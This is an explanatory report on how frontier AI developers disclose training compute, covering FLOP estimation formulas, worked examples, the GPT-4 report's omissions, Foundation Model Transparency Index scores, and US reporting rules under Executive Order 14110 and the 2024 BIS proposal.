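# Disclosure of Training Compute by Frontier AI Developers

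## Training compute and the forms in which it is disclosed

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A FLOP total measures the amount of computation, whereas the FLOP per second figures that chip makers quote measure speed.

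Policymakers treat total training compute as a rough guide to how capable and risky a model may be. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) describes recent laws that attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. But few developers publish the number. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a Stanford-led scoring of what AI companies disclose, found that only IBM and Writer, out of 14 companies, gave the compute of their final training run.

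A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers train such a model. In pre-training, the model works through an enormous body of examples, mostly by predicting the next token. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Post-training, which refines the model, includes supervised fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones.

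Pre-training has usually taken most of the compute, but post-training's share is growing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, estimates that supervised fine-tuning added only about 1% to the pre-training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B. It puts the post-training share at about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

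### Estimating from the model's design

Developers and outsiders alike estimate the total, and they have two formulas for it. The architecture-based estimate starts from the model itself:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. If the developer trains on the same data several times, each pass counts towards D.

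The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the model turns the token into a prediction, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. As *CWM* (2025) explains, this takes about twice as many operations, or 4 per parameter, because it calculates how both the parameters and the inputs to each layer affect the error. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out this rule, and most later estimates follow it.

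The rule leaves out part of the compute used for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to others in the text. That part grows with the length of the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, ignored it because it typically came to less than 10% of the total. The omission still seems small for much larger training runs. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8×10^25 FLOP from the simple formula with 4.06×10^25 from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%.

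In reinforcement learning, the model first generates answers, which takes only forward passes, at about 2 operations per parameter per token. Learning from those answers then takes the usual 6. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) also counts failed attempts, so a problem that takes R tries to answer correctly requires R times as much compute for sampling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds a forward pass through a reference model, which brings the total to about 10 operations per parameter for each generated token. An estimate of 6 · P · D that uses only the pre-training tokens therefore covers only pre-training.

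The choice of P can cause a much larger error. A dense model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of its network into many sub-networks, the "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them, so P must count only the parameters active for each token. For a hypothetical model with 700 billion parameters, 70 billion of them active, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6.3×10^24 FLOP with the active count and 6.3×10^25 with the total count. The second figure is ten times too high and wrongly puts the model over the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which EU law presumes "systemic risk". Readers cannot use the formula for a mixture-of-experts model if the developer publishes only the total parameter count.

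### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware-based estimate ignores the model's design and starts from the machines:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips and L is how long they ran, in seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, which the manufacturer publishes. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the run achieved. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

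H depends on the chip and the number format. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which give developers both formulas, use 989 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's H100. Formats with fewer bits run faster. According to Erben and colleagues, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed. A reader who guesses the wrong format can therefore get half or double the correct figure, even if every other input is right.

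Outsiders seldom know U, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, gives a range of 30% to 50% in its method page, *Estimation*, for large distributed runs.

When a developer has published enough to use both formulas, the results are fairly close. Erben and colleagues found that, across 23 such models in Epoch AI's database, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Epoch AI favours the architecture-based estimate because it needs no guess about utilisation, and the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI companies, calls it the more precise. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based estimate for regulation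 because it counts all the computation the chips performed and lets developers keep their designs private. The two positions differ mostly because they serve different readers, since a regulator with access to the developer's logs can look up the utilisation figure that a member of the public would have to guess.

### One model, both ways

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. From the architecture:

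6 × (70×10^9) × (15×10^12) = 6.3×10^24 FLOP

If the developer used H100s at 40% utilisation, each chip would deliver about 3.96×10^14 FLOP per second, or 1.42×10^18 FLOP per hour. Dividing the total by that hourly figure gives 4.4 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). A cluster of 4,096 chips would need 45 days.

The hardware formula runs the same sum in the other direction. Forty-five days is 3,888,000 seconds, so:

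4,096 × 3,888,000 × (9.89×10^14) × 0.4 = 6.3×10^24 FLOP

The match is exact only because the example fixes utilisation in advance. A reader who knew the GPU-hours and the chip, and assumed utilisation of 30% to 50%, would estimate between 4.7×10^24 and 7.9×10^24 FLOP.

### What a developer can publish

Developers rarely publish every factor. The table shows what the developer of this hypothetical model might disclose, assuming that chips rent for $2 an hour and that the model's predecessor was trained with a fifth of the compute.

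| Form of disclosure | For the invented model | What a reader can calculate | What the reader has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP total | 6.3×10^24 FLOP | Distance from any threshold; ratio to other published totals | Which stages the total covers |
| GPU-hours | 4.4 million H100-hours | Roughly 4.7 to 7.9×10^24 FLOP | Utilisation and number format |
| Chips and duration | 4,096 H100s for 45 days | The same range, and the size of the cluster | The same, and that every chip ran throughout |
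| Cost | $8.8 million | Roughly 3×10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, at $1.50 to $3 an hour | Price, chip, utilisation and number format |
| Comparison | Five times the previous model | A ratio | The previous model's total |
| Threshold statement | Below 10^25 FLOP | An upper limit | Everything else |

GPU-hours can be converted into an estimate of training compute if the developer names the chip. In one example, the European Commission starts with the 370,000 H100-hours reported in a language model's model card (the document published with it), assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at 6.5×10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI did the same for OpenAI's ImageGPT from the phrase "roughly 2500 V100-days", though it had to guess both the utilisation and the number format.

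Estimating compute from training duration also requires the number of chips. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of disclosure across successive model releases, therefore gives no credit for hardware when a developer names the chip but omits the quantity. Outsiders can also use hardware and duration to estimate a compute total that the developer has not disclosed. For example, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave DeepSeek credit for disclosing its hardware and training duration but none for a compute figure.

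Converting a cost figure into FLOP requires one more assumption, the price of compute. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) calculates that an Nvidia A100 at $1.50 an hour and 40% utilisation costs 3.4×10^-18 dollars per FLOP, or about 3×10^17 FLOP per dollar. It is harder to know what the money paid for. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model. Casper and colleagues object that this left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3. A FLOP estimate based on the $6 million would leave out that training too.

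Comparing a model's training compute with that of another model is only as informative as the figure available for the other model. If a company says it trained each model with ten times the compute of the last but publishes no totals, the comparisons alone don't give the compute used for any of them. One reliable total for any model in the series would be enough to calculate the rest.

A developer discloses the least by stating only that a model stayed under a threshold, but it can also publish the calculation. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model for legal and other professional work, applies N · L · H · U to each training stage. The largest stage used 128 Nvidia B200 chips for 1,021,968 seconds at an estimated 85% utilisation, or 2.5×10^23 FLOP. All the stages together used 4.6×10^23 FLOP and 87,842 GPU-hours, and the report concludes that the model is well below 10^25. The 85% figure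 is high compared with the ranges above, and the developer took its utilisation values from training a smaller model. A flat 30% would reduce the total by more than half. For the stages in the table, compute would be below the threshold at any utilisation, since even chips running at full peak speed would have reached only 7.1×10^23 FLOP.

### Who receives the figure, and what the law wants it for

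All of these forms can be public or confidential. Anyone can read a model card, but a developer may also give a figure to a government that never releases it. Under the EU AI Act, for example, developers give technical documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request, and the Commission undertakes to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information it obtains. So a missing public figure does not prove that nobody outside the company has one, and a new reporting duty may add nothing to what the public knows.

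Laws also differ in how they use compute. Some require the developer to record or report a figure, while others use compute only to determine which developers or models are covered. The 2025 US export rule that Casper and colleagues cite was of the second kind. It controlled the export of model weights, the trained parameters, once training had passed 10^26 FLOP. A developer under such a rule has to know whether its model exceeds the threshold, but the threshold itself does not require the developer to publish the figure. California's SB 53 also sets its threshold in operations. The EU AI Act both sets a threshold, at 10^25 FLOP, and requires documentation of the compute used.

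When a developer accepts that a rule with a compute threshold applies to its model, it in effect admits that the model's training compute reached that threshold. This inference is not certain in the EU, where the Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk on other criteria.

### Consistency, verifiability and completeness

The first of three tests for any of these disclosures is consistency, which means that two figures measure the same thing in the same way. Readers often cannot check this because, as Erben and colleagues observe, developers seldom report training compute and often omit their estimation method when they do. Developers and researchers also disagree about which activities to count. Epoch AI includes the training of any base model that a developer built upon, whereas the total in *Thomson* covers only the training its developer added. The same model could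 therefore have two different totals, even if both were calculated honestly.

A compute figure is verifiable if someone other than the developer can confirm it from independent evidence. Readers can redo the calculations in *Thomson* from its own table and get the same results, but they must take the developer's word for the chip counts and running times. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* points out that the thresholds in the EU AI Act and SB 53 also rely on self-reports. Erben and colleagues think the companies that supply computing power could help confirm a rough hardware-based estimate. An architecture-based estimate would require details of the design and the size of the training data, which developers guard more closely.

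Completeness is how much of the computation a figure covers. A total for the final training run leaves out experiments and failed runs, which is why *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores research and development compute separately. It can also leave out work done by another company. The *Thomson* model began as Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, and the table has no row for the compute used to train Qwen3.5-397B. The table shows that the added training was far below 10^25 FLOP, but not whether the combined total was also far below it.

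## 2023: GPT-4's report omits compute and researchers begin to measure the gap

Before 2023, OpenAI and Google published compute totals for some of their largest language models. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* lists 3.14×10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, along with the inputs to the architecture formula, 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The same table includes totals that OpenAI calculated for Google's T5 and BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa from their parameter and token counts.

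Google used the hardware formula for LaMDA, a model built for conversation. According to *LaMDA* (2022), 1,024 of Google's TPU v3 chips ran for 57.7 days at 56.5% of a peak speed of 123 trillion FLOP per second, which comes to 3.55×10^23 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 2.5×10^24 FLOP, about eight times the GPT-3 total, for PaLM, a larger Google model with 540 billion parameters.

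Published figures did not always agree. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* also lists the largest LaMDA model at 5.54×10^23 FLOP, 56% more than Google's LaMDA paper gives. The higher figure matches the architecture formula's result for 137 billion parameters and 674 billion tokens. Readers could still see the inputs to both figures and notice the discrepancy.

### What OpenAI withheld

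OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction, and training method. These omissions removed the inputs to both formulas. The report cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reasons. OpenAI said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

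Compute does appear in the report, but only as a ratio. OpenAI wanted to show that it could predict a large model's performance from small ones. It fitted a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The curve has the form

L(C) = a · C^b + c

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants that OpenAI fitted to the data. The graph's compute axis, however, sets GPT-4 at 1. If T is GPT-4's true total and x is a model's share of it, then C = x · T and the curve becomes

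L = (a · T^b) · x^b + c

A reader can estimate b, c and the value of the whole bracket from the graph, but needs a FLOP total for at least one of the models to separate T from a.

Outsiders still tried to estimate what the report left out. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense*, a paper from the same month (2023), uses the graph and published scaling laws to estimate that GPT-4 would have needed about 28 trillion training tokens. The largest dataset anyone had reported was 1.4 trillion tokens. Assuming that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model, the paper then settles on 2 trillion as more realistic, a fourteenth of its first estimate.

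Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, ranked competition first of the two reasons in an interview with The Verge published the day after the launch (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He called safety "not yet as salient a reason", though he expected that to change as models became able to do more harm. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in the past. Less than two years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "on the wrong side of history" for its lack of openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025).

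The critics in Vincent's article cared more about training data than about compute. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic argued that people need to know what data a model was trained on to judge where it will fail. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details, but did not want individual companies to make such decisions alone.

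### Google and Anthropic

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, searched what developers had made public by 15 September 2023 and found no adequate compute figure for Google's and Anthropic's leading models, PaLM 2 and Claude 2. Anthropic supported disclosure in general. In *Model reporting and information sharing*, it promised a model card with every future release and argued that such documents allow oversight. Its list of what a card covers includes purpose, limitations, training data and performance, but not compute.

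In December, Google published *Gemini* (2023), its report on the Gemini models. The report states that Google trained the largest model, Gemini Ultra, on TPU v4 chips housed in several data centres in groups of 4,096, but omits the number of groups and the length of the run. It gives a "goodput" of 97%, which is the share of elapsed time spent on useful training steps. This differs from utilisation because the chips may run far below their peak speed during those steps. Google gave parameter counts only for the two smallest models, which it designed to run on phones and similar devices.

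### What a rival could learn from one number

OpenAI cited competition as a reason for withholding a long list of details, but gave no separate reason for withholding compute. The obvious concern is that a compute total helps rivals infer a model's size and the method behind it, though how much it helps depends on what else they know.

Suppose a developer publishes a training compute figure of 5×10^25 FLOP, rounded to one significant digit. A rival can use C ≈ 6 · P · D to estimate that parameters times training tokens is roughly 8.3×10^24, but that product is compatible with a huge model trained on little data or a much smaller one trained on a lot. Two models from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, are an example. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 325 billion tokens, at 5.46×10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.34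 trillion tokens, comes to 5.63×10^23. A rival could not tell from these totals that Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and was trained on about a quarter of the data.

A second clue changes this. The Chinchilla researchers had worked out how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, and Chinchilla itself used about 19 tokens per parameter. A rival who knows that a developer kept to that ratio can replace D with 19 · P:

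C ≈ 6 · P · 19 · P = 114 · P², so P ≈ √(C / 114)

Under the Chinchilla approach, 5×10^25 FLOP implies about 660 billion parameters and 12.6 trillion tokens. Google reported in *Gemini* that it followed this approach when choosing the number of tokens for its largest models. Disclosing Gemini Ultra's total FLOP would therefore have helped rivals estimate its size.

Rounding the compute figure would not have done much to hide the model's size for Google, because P depends on the square root of C, so an error of 10% in C becomes an error of about 5% in P. The ratio of tokens to parameters matters far more. At 10 tokens per parameter, the same compute implies 910 billion parameters, and at 40 it implies 460 billion. If the model were a mixture of experts, the calculation would give only the active parameters. A developer that wants to publish compute but hide its model's size should withhold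 the ratio, and can then give the total compute to several digits.

The total reveals less about method, because it doesn't show how the developer chose its data or designed the training. A rival whose model does worse with the same compute learns only that a better method exists. The most commercially valuable information a rival can get from the total is probably roughly how many chips it would need, and for how long, to attempt a model on the same scale.

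Bommasani and colleagues think disclosure is unlikely to do serious damage to a business on 82 of their 100 indicators, because at least one developer satisfied each of them. This reasoning does not extend to compute, because the FLOP total was among the 18 indicators that no developer satisfied. The GPT-3 and LaMDA papers are better evidence that a company can publish a total and stay in business, though both came out before ChatGPT, when less money was at stake.

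The safety reason is even weaker for withholding compute alone. Sutskever worried that people could use powerful models, or knowledge of how to build them, to cause harm, but no one can build a model from a FLOP total. Publishing the total could encourage others to train at the same scale, but then the safety argument rests on the same effect as the competition argument.

### What a published total is good for

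Oversight is the most common argument for disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, argues that transparency improves accountability, competition and public trust. It calls thresholds, including those in FLOP, imperfect but necessary. A figure with one significant digit is nearly always enough to show whether a model exceeds a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The only ambiguous figure is 1×10^25, which could stand for anything from 0.95×10^25 to 1.5×10^25. But a regulator can apply a threshold using a confidential figure, so the oversight argument supports reporting to governments more strongly than it supports publication. Publication lets people outside government check that the regulator has applied the rule to the right models.

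The public does need the training compute figure for forecasting. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that predicting future capabilities accurately is important for safety, and OpenAI hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Outside researchers cannot compare models from different developers on one compute scale if each developer sets its own model's compute at 1. A rounded figure would also be enough here. If the exponent b were −0.05, a value chosen for illustration, a 10% error in C would change the part of the loss that depends on compute by about 0.5%.

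Disclosing total training compute would also make some safety claims easier to check. OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's performance on a subset of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It recorded the predictions before training ended. If such predictions work, a developer can prepare for a dangerous ability before a model has it. To test OpenAI's claim, an outsider would need compute figures for GPT-4 and the smaller models, and would have to trust OpenAI to report them accurately.

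Of the arguments for disclosing compute, the environmental one has the clearest examples of researchers using the figures. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave no energy total, but other researchers could use its FLOP figure to estimate one. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, divides that figure by the speed of 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips to get about 13 days of training, then estimates the energy from the training time. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) combines the FLOP figure with OpenAI's own measurements of chip speed, chip power and data-centre overhead, and reports that training used 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

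Compute is nevertheless a poor substitute for an energy figure. LaMDA took 13% more FLOP to train than GPT-3, but Google put its energy use at 451 megawatt-hours, about a third of GPT-3's, and its emissions at 26 tonnes, about a twentieth. The difference in emissions was larger because Google's electricity produced much less carbon per unit. Scaling GPT-3's emissions by FLOP would have overestimated LaMDA's more than twentyfold. A developer that wants to account for its environmental impact should publish energy and emissions directly, which it can do without revealing the compute total.

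### The July 2023 commitments

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 do not mention training compute. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) names the seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

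The July agreement, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. One is to publish a report with every significant new model, covering safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. Another is to work towards sharing information about risks and dangerous capabilities with governments and other companies. A company could meet these commitments without disclosing a compute figure to anyone.

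The commitments that concern particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful" than any on the market. The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples but does not define "powerful". Compute could have served as a rough measure, but the developers of the four language models had not published totals for them. The commitments also do not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story.

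### The first Foundation Model Transparency Index

In October 2023 Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford, MIT and Princeton scored the transparency of ten AI companies, each on its leading model, against 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 32 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and compute; 33 concern the model itself; and 35 concern its distribution and use. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies, judged only on information it has made public.

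Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed 85.2% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies then had two weeks to object. Eight did, contesting an average of 8.75 scores each and gaining an average of 1.25 points. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the same 100 indicators, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* changed many of them, so the 2025 scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

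The average score was 37 out of 100. Meta scored highest with 54 and Amazon lowest with 12. The average on the seven compute indicators was 17%. These indicators cover the FLOP total, the duration of development, the type and amount of hardware, the hardware's owner, energy use, carbon emissions and wider environmental effects.

| Developer | Model | Compute points (of 7) | What earned them |
|---|---|---|---|
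| Meta | Llama 2 | 4 | Duration, hardware owner, energy, carbon |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | 4 | Duration, hardware, hardware owner, carbon |
| Hugging Face | BLOOMZ | 1 | Hardware |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 1 | Hardware owner |
| Google | PaLM 2 | 1 | Hardware owner |
| Cohere | Command | 1 | Hardware owner |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | 0 | – |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 0 | – |
| Inflection | Inflection-1 | 0 | – |
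| Amazon | Titan Text | 0 | – |

All ten companies scored zero for the FLOP total, although the indicator requires only one significant digit and no breakdown by training stage. The developer must also make clear whether the figure covers a single run or includes other work, such as additional runs. Bommasani and colleagues were surprised that no company met this standard, since several had published enough for an outsider to estimate a total or an upper limit. Because the indicator is scored yes or no, a developer that published most of the inputs gets the same zero as one that published none.

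It also makes some companies look more open about compute than they were. Five of the 12 points in the table are for naming the hardware's owner, which doesn't show how much computation took place. Without those five, the only companies with any points are Meta, Stability AI and Hugging Face, the three whose models anyone could download. The seven companies that kept their models' weights private, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, earned no points for chips, time, energy or emissions.

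## October 2023 to January 2025: compulsory reports to the US government

On 30 October 2023, three months after the voluntary commitments, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed federal agencies on AI. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report.

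The order defines a dual-use foundation model mainly by its abilities. It is a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A company cannot be sure before training that a model will fit this description, but it does know roughly how much compute it plans to use. The order set numerical thresholds that applied until Commerce wrote its own:

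| Subject of the report | Threshold | Did the order require a compute figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training | No |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training | No |
| Computing clusters | Peak capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre with fast links between machines | Yes, the cluster's total computing power |

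The thresholds covered both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid them by changing the number format. Performing 10^26 operations would take about 70 million H100-hours and cost about $140 million, assuming 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour as in the earlier worked example. A cluster of about 100,000 H100s would reach the cluster threshold and could complete such a run in 29 days.

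For models, the order used compute only to decide who had to report. Companies had to describe their current and planned training activities and how they protected them, state who owned and held the model weights and how they secured them, and give the results of red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws and dangerous abilities). The order did not list a compute total among the required items, although the phrase "any ongoing or planned activities" was broad enough for Commerce to ask for one. A company could comply with the text by reporting that a training run existed.

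The compute figure required in the cluster reports measured capacity, not the computation any model had used. Capacity still sets an upper limit on that computation. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second can perform at most 7.8×10^26 operations in 90 days, so a regulator could reject any higher claim for a model trained there in that time.

Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules under which US cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models. These reports would have given the government evidence from someone other than the developer. But they only had to include the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, and they did not cover American customers.

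Biden based the developers' duty to report on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president wide powers in support of national defence. Section 705 lets the president require reports, inspect a company's records and premises, and take sworn testimony. It also prohibits the government from publishing what it collects unless the president finds that keeping it secret would harm national defence.

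### The survey of January 2024

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests* quotes Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, as saying companies would have to share information "every time they train a new large language model". She overstated the duty, since most new language models were trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

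Three days after the survey went out, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that the government had compelled the developers of the most powerful systems to report. BIS later confirmed in a Federal Register notice (2024) that it had collected information through the survey. Neither document names a company that replied, gives the number of replies, or gives a compute total for any model. BIS's accompanying press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls the exercise a "pilot survey" and also gives no results.

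In the notice, published in September 2024, more than seven months after the survey, BIS gave one estimate, putting the number of companies above the model and cluster thresholds at "between zero and 15". The range may be wide because the replies left the number unclear, or because BIS wanted to protect the companies. The notice also states that the 10^26 threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". This was the most informative sentence the government published about training compute, but BIS cited a public review by Epoch AI researchers for it, not its own survey.

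No model released while the order was in force is publicly known to have crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8×10^25 by the simple formula, or 38% of the threshold. Companies also had to report planned training, so the government may have learned of larger runs before the public did. A run still under way in January 2025 could have passed the threshold before any model from it was released.

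### The proposed rule of September 2024

The survey took place only once, but the order required reports "on an ongoing basis". BIS proposed a permanent system on 9 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. Under the proposal, any US company conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, or planning one within six months, would have to notify BIS by email each quarter. For example, a notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October.

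BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing left to report would still have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

The questions had to cover the order's three subjects, plus other information about safety, reliability or national security. The list again omitted training compute, and it also omitted cluster capacity, which the order required companies to report. BIS could still have asked for both, because under the proposal the questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. From the quarterly notice alone, the government would have learned that a run was above 10^26 but not by how much.

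The proposal explained what to count in more detail than the order did. It defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and expressly included pre-training and fine-tuning, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The definition would also cover a failed run or a model that the company never released. It probably excludes using one model to write training data for another, because the first model is not learning.

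The definition gives no rule for adding stages together. A developer that uses 8×10^25 operations for pre-training and 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning uses 1.1×10^26 in total. It would have to report under the order, whose threshold applies to the compute used to train a model. The proposed rule's threshold applies to a "training run", and if the two stages are separate runs, neither reaches 10^26. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, complained that "training run" was unclear and asked BIS for consistent guidance on measuring compute. The complaint was fair, and the ambiguity mattered more as developers used more compute for post-training.

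The BIS proposal did specify that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, as in the 6 · P · D formula, even though chips often do both in a single step. A developer that counted each such step as one operation would report a run of 1.6×10^26 operations as 8×10^25. For clusters, the proposal specifies peak speed "without sparsity". Sparsity is a chip feature that skips some multiplications by zero. Nvidia's advertised speed for the H100 is twice as high with sparsity, so this instruction removed another possible twofold discrepancy.

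### Objections and replies

Critics first attacked the legal basis. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that the Defense Production Act exists to boost production, build stockpiles and secure physical goods, and that compulsory disclosure about AI has little to do with these. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, called the act an emergency law that the government should not use in ordinary times.

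Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, replied that section 705 is broadly worded and that the Act's definition of national defence extends to critical infrastructure and homeland security. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for non-military purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. BIS argued that the armed forces would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know who was building them and how reliable they were.

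Bullock has the stronger argument on the wording of the law, though he acknowledges that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys and that indefinite reporting was new. No court decided the matter. Bullock thought that probably only a company required to report could sue, and the leading developers that commented on the proposal did not oppose compulsory reporting in principle.

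The Center for Data Innovation objected in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that compute is a poor measure of risk, because a model trained with less compute may perform better and be more dangerous than a larger one. The centre wanted thresholds based on performance. These would identify dangerous existing models more accurately, but nobody can test a model six months before training it, and compute is one of the few things a company can report at that stage. The lower threshold for biological models partly addressed the problem of small but risky systems, and the order required Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. Companies would still not have had to report a general-purpose model with dangerous abilities if its training compute was below 10^26 operations.

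Industry groups also considered quarterly reports too much work. BIS estimated 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, which is 333 hours each for 15 companies. CCIA thought the real figure would be far higher, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which surveyed its members, agreed in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024). The Chamber treated 333 hours as BIS's maximum for each company, but it is the lowest average the estimate allows, since the average would be higher with fewer companies (1,000 hours each for five). The Chamber asked for annual reports, CCIA for annual or twice-yearly ones, and Anthropic, according to Bullock, for twice-yearly ones.

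AI safety groups wanted the government to receive information more often. Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that BIS might not learn of a serious incident for two and a half months. It wanted BIS to be able to request information around the start of a large training run or the release of a model. MIRI (2024), a research institute concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, expected that BIS might need shorter intervals between reports once AI sped up AI research.

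Reporting a compute total would have accounted for very little of this burden. A company about to spend more than $100 million on a training run has already calculated how many chips it needs and for how long. The Chamber described the work as involving teams for red-teaming, infrastructure, forecasting customer demand and legal advice. BIS could have required companies to report planned compute before each run and actual compute afterwards for a small part of the cost.

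Companies also worried about leaks. CCIA and the Chamber wanted an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, and CCIA objected to sending such sensitive information by email. BIS had already promised to treat the answers as confidential under section 705, which addressed the concern about publication but not the one about theft. A list of the country's largest planned training runs would have been valuable to foreign spies.

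The Center for Data Innovation also raised the problem that open-source projects may have many contributors and no clear owner of the weights. This probably affected few reporting developers in 2024, because BIS expected only "well-resourced technology companies" to exceed the thresholds, and an informal group of volunteers could not have paid for 10^26 operations.

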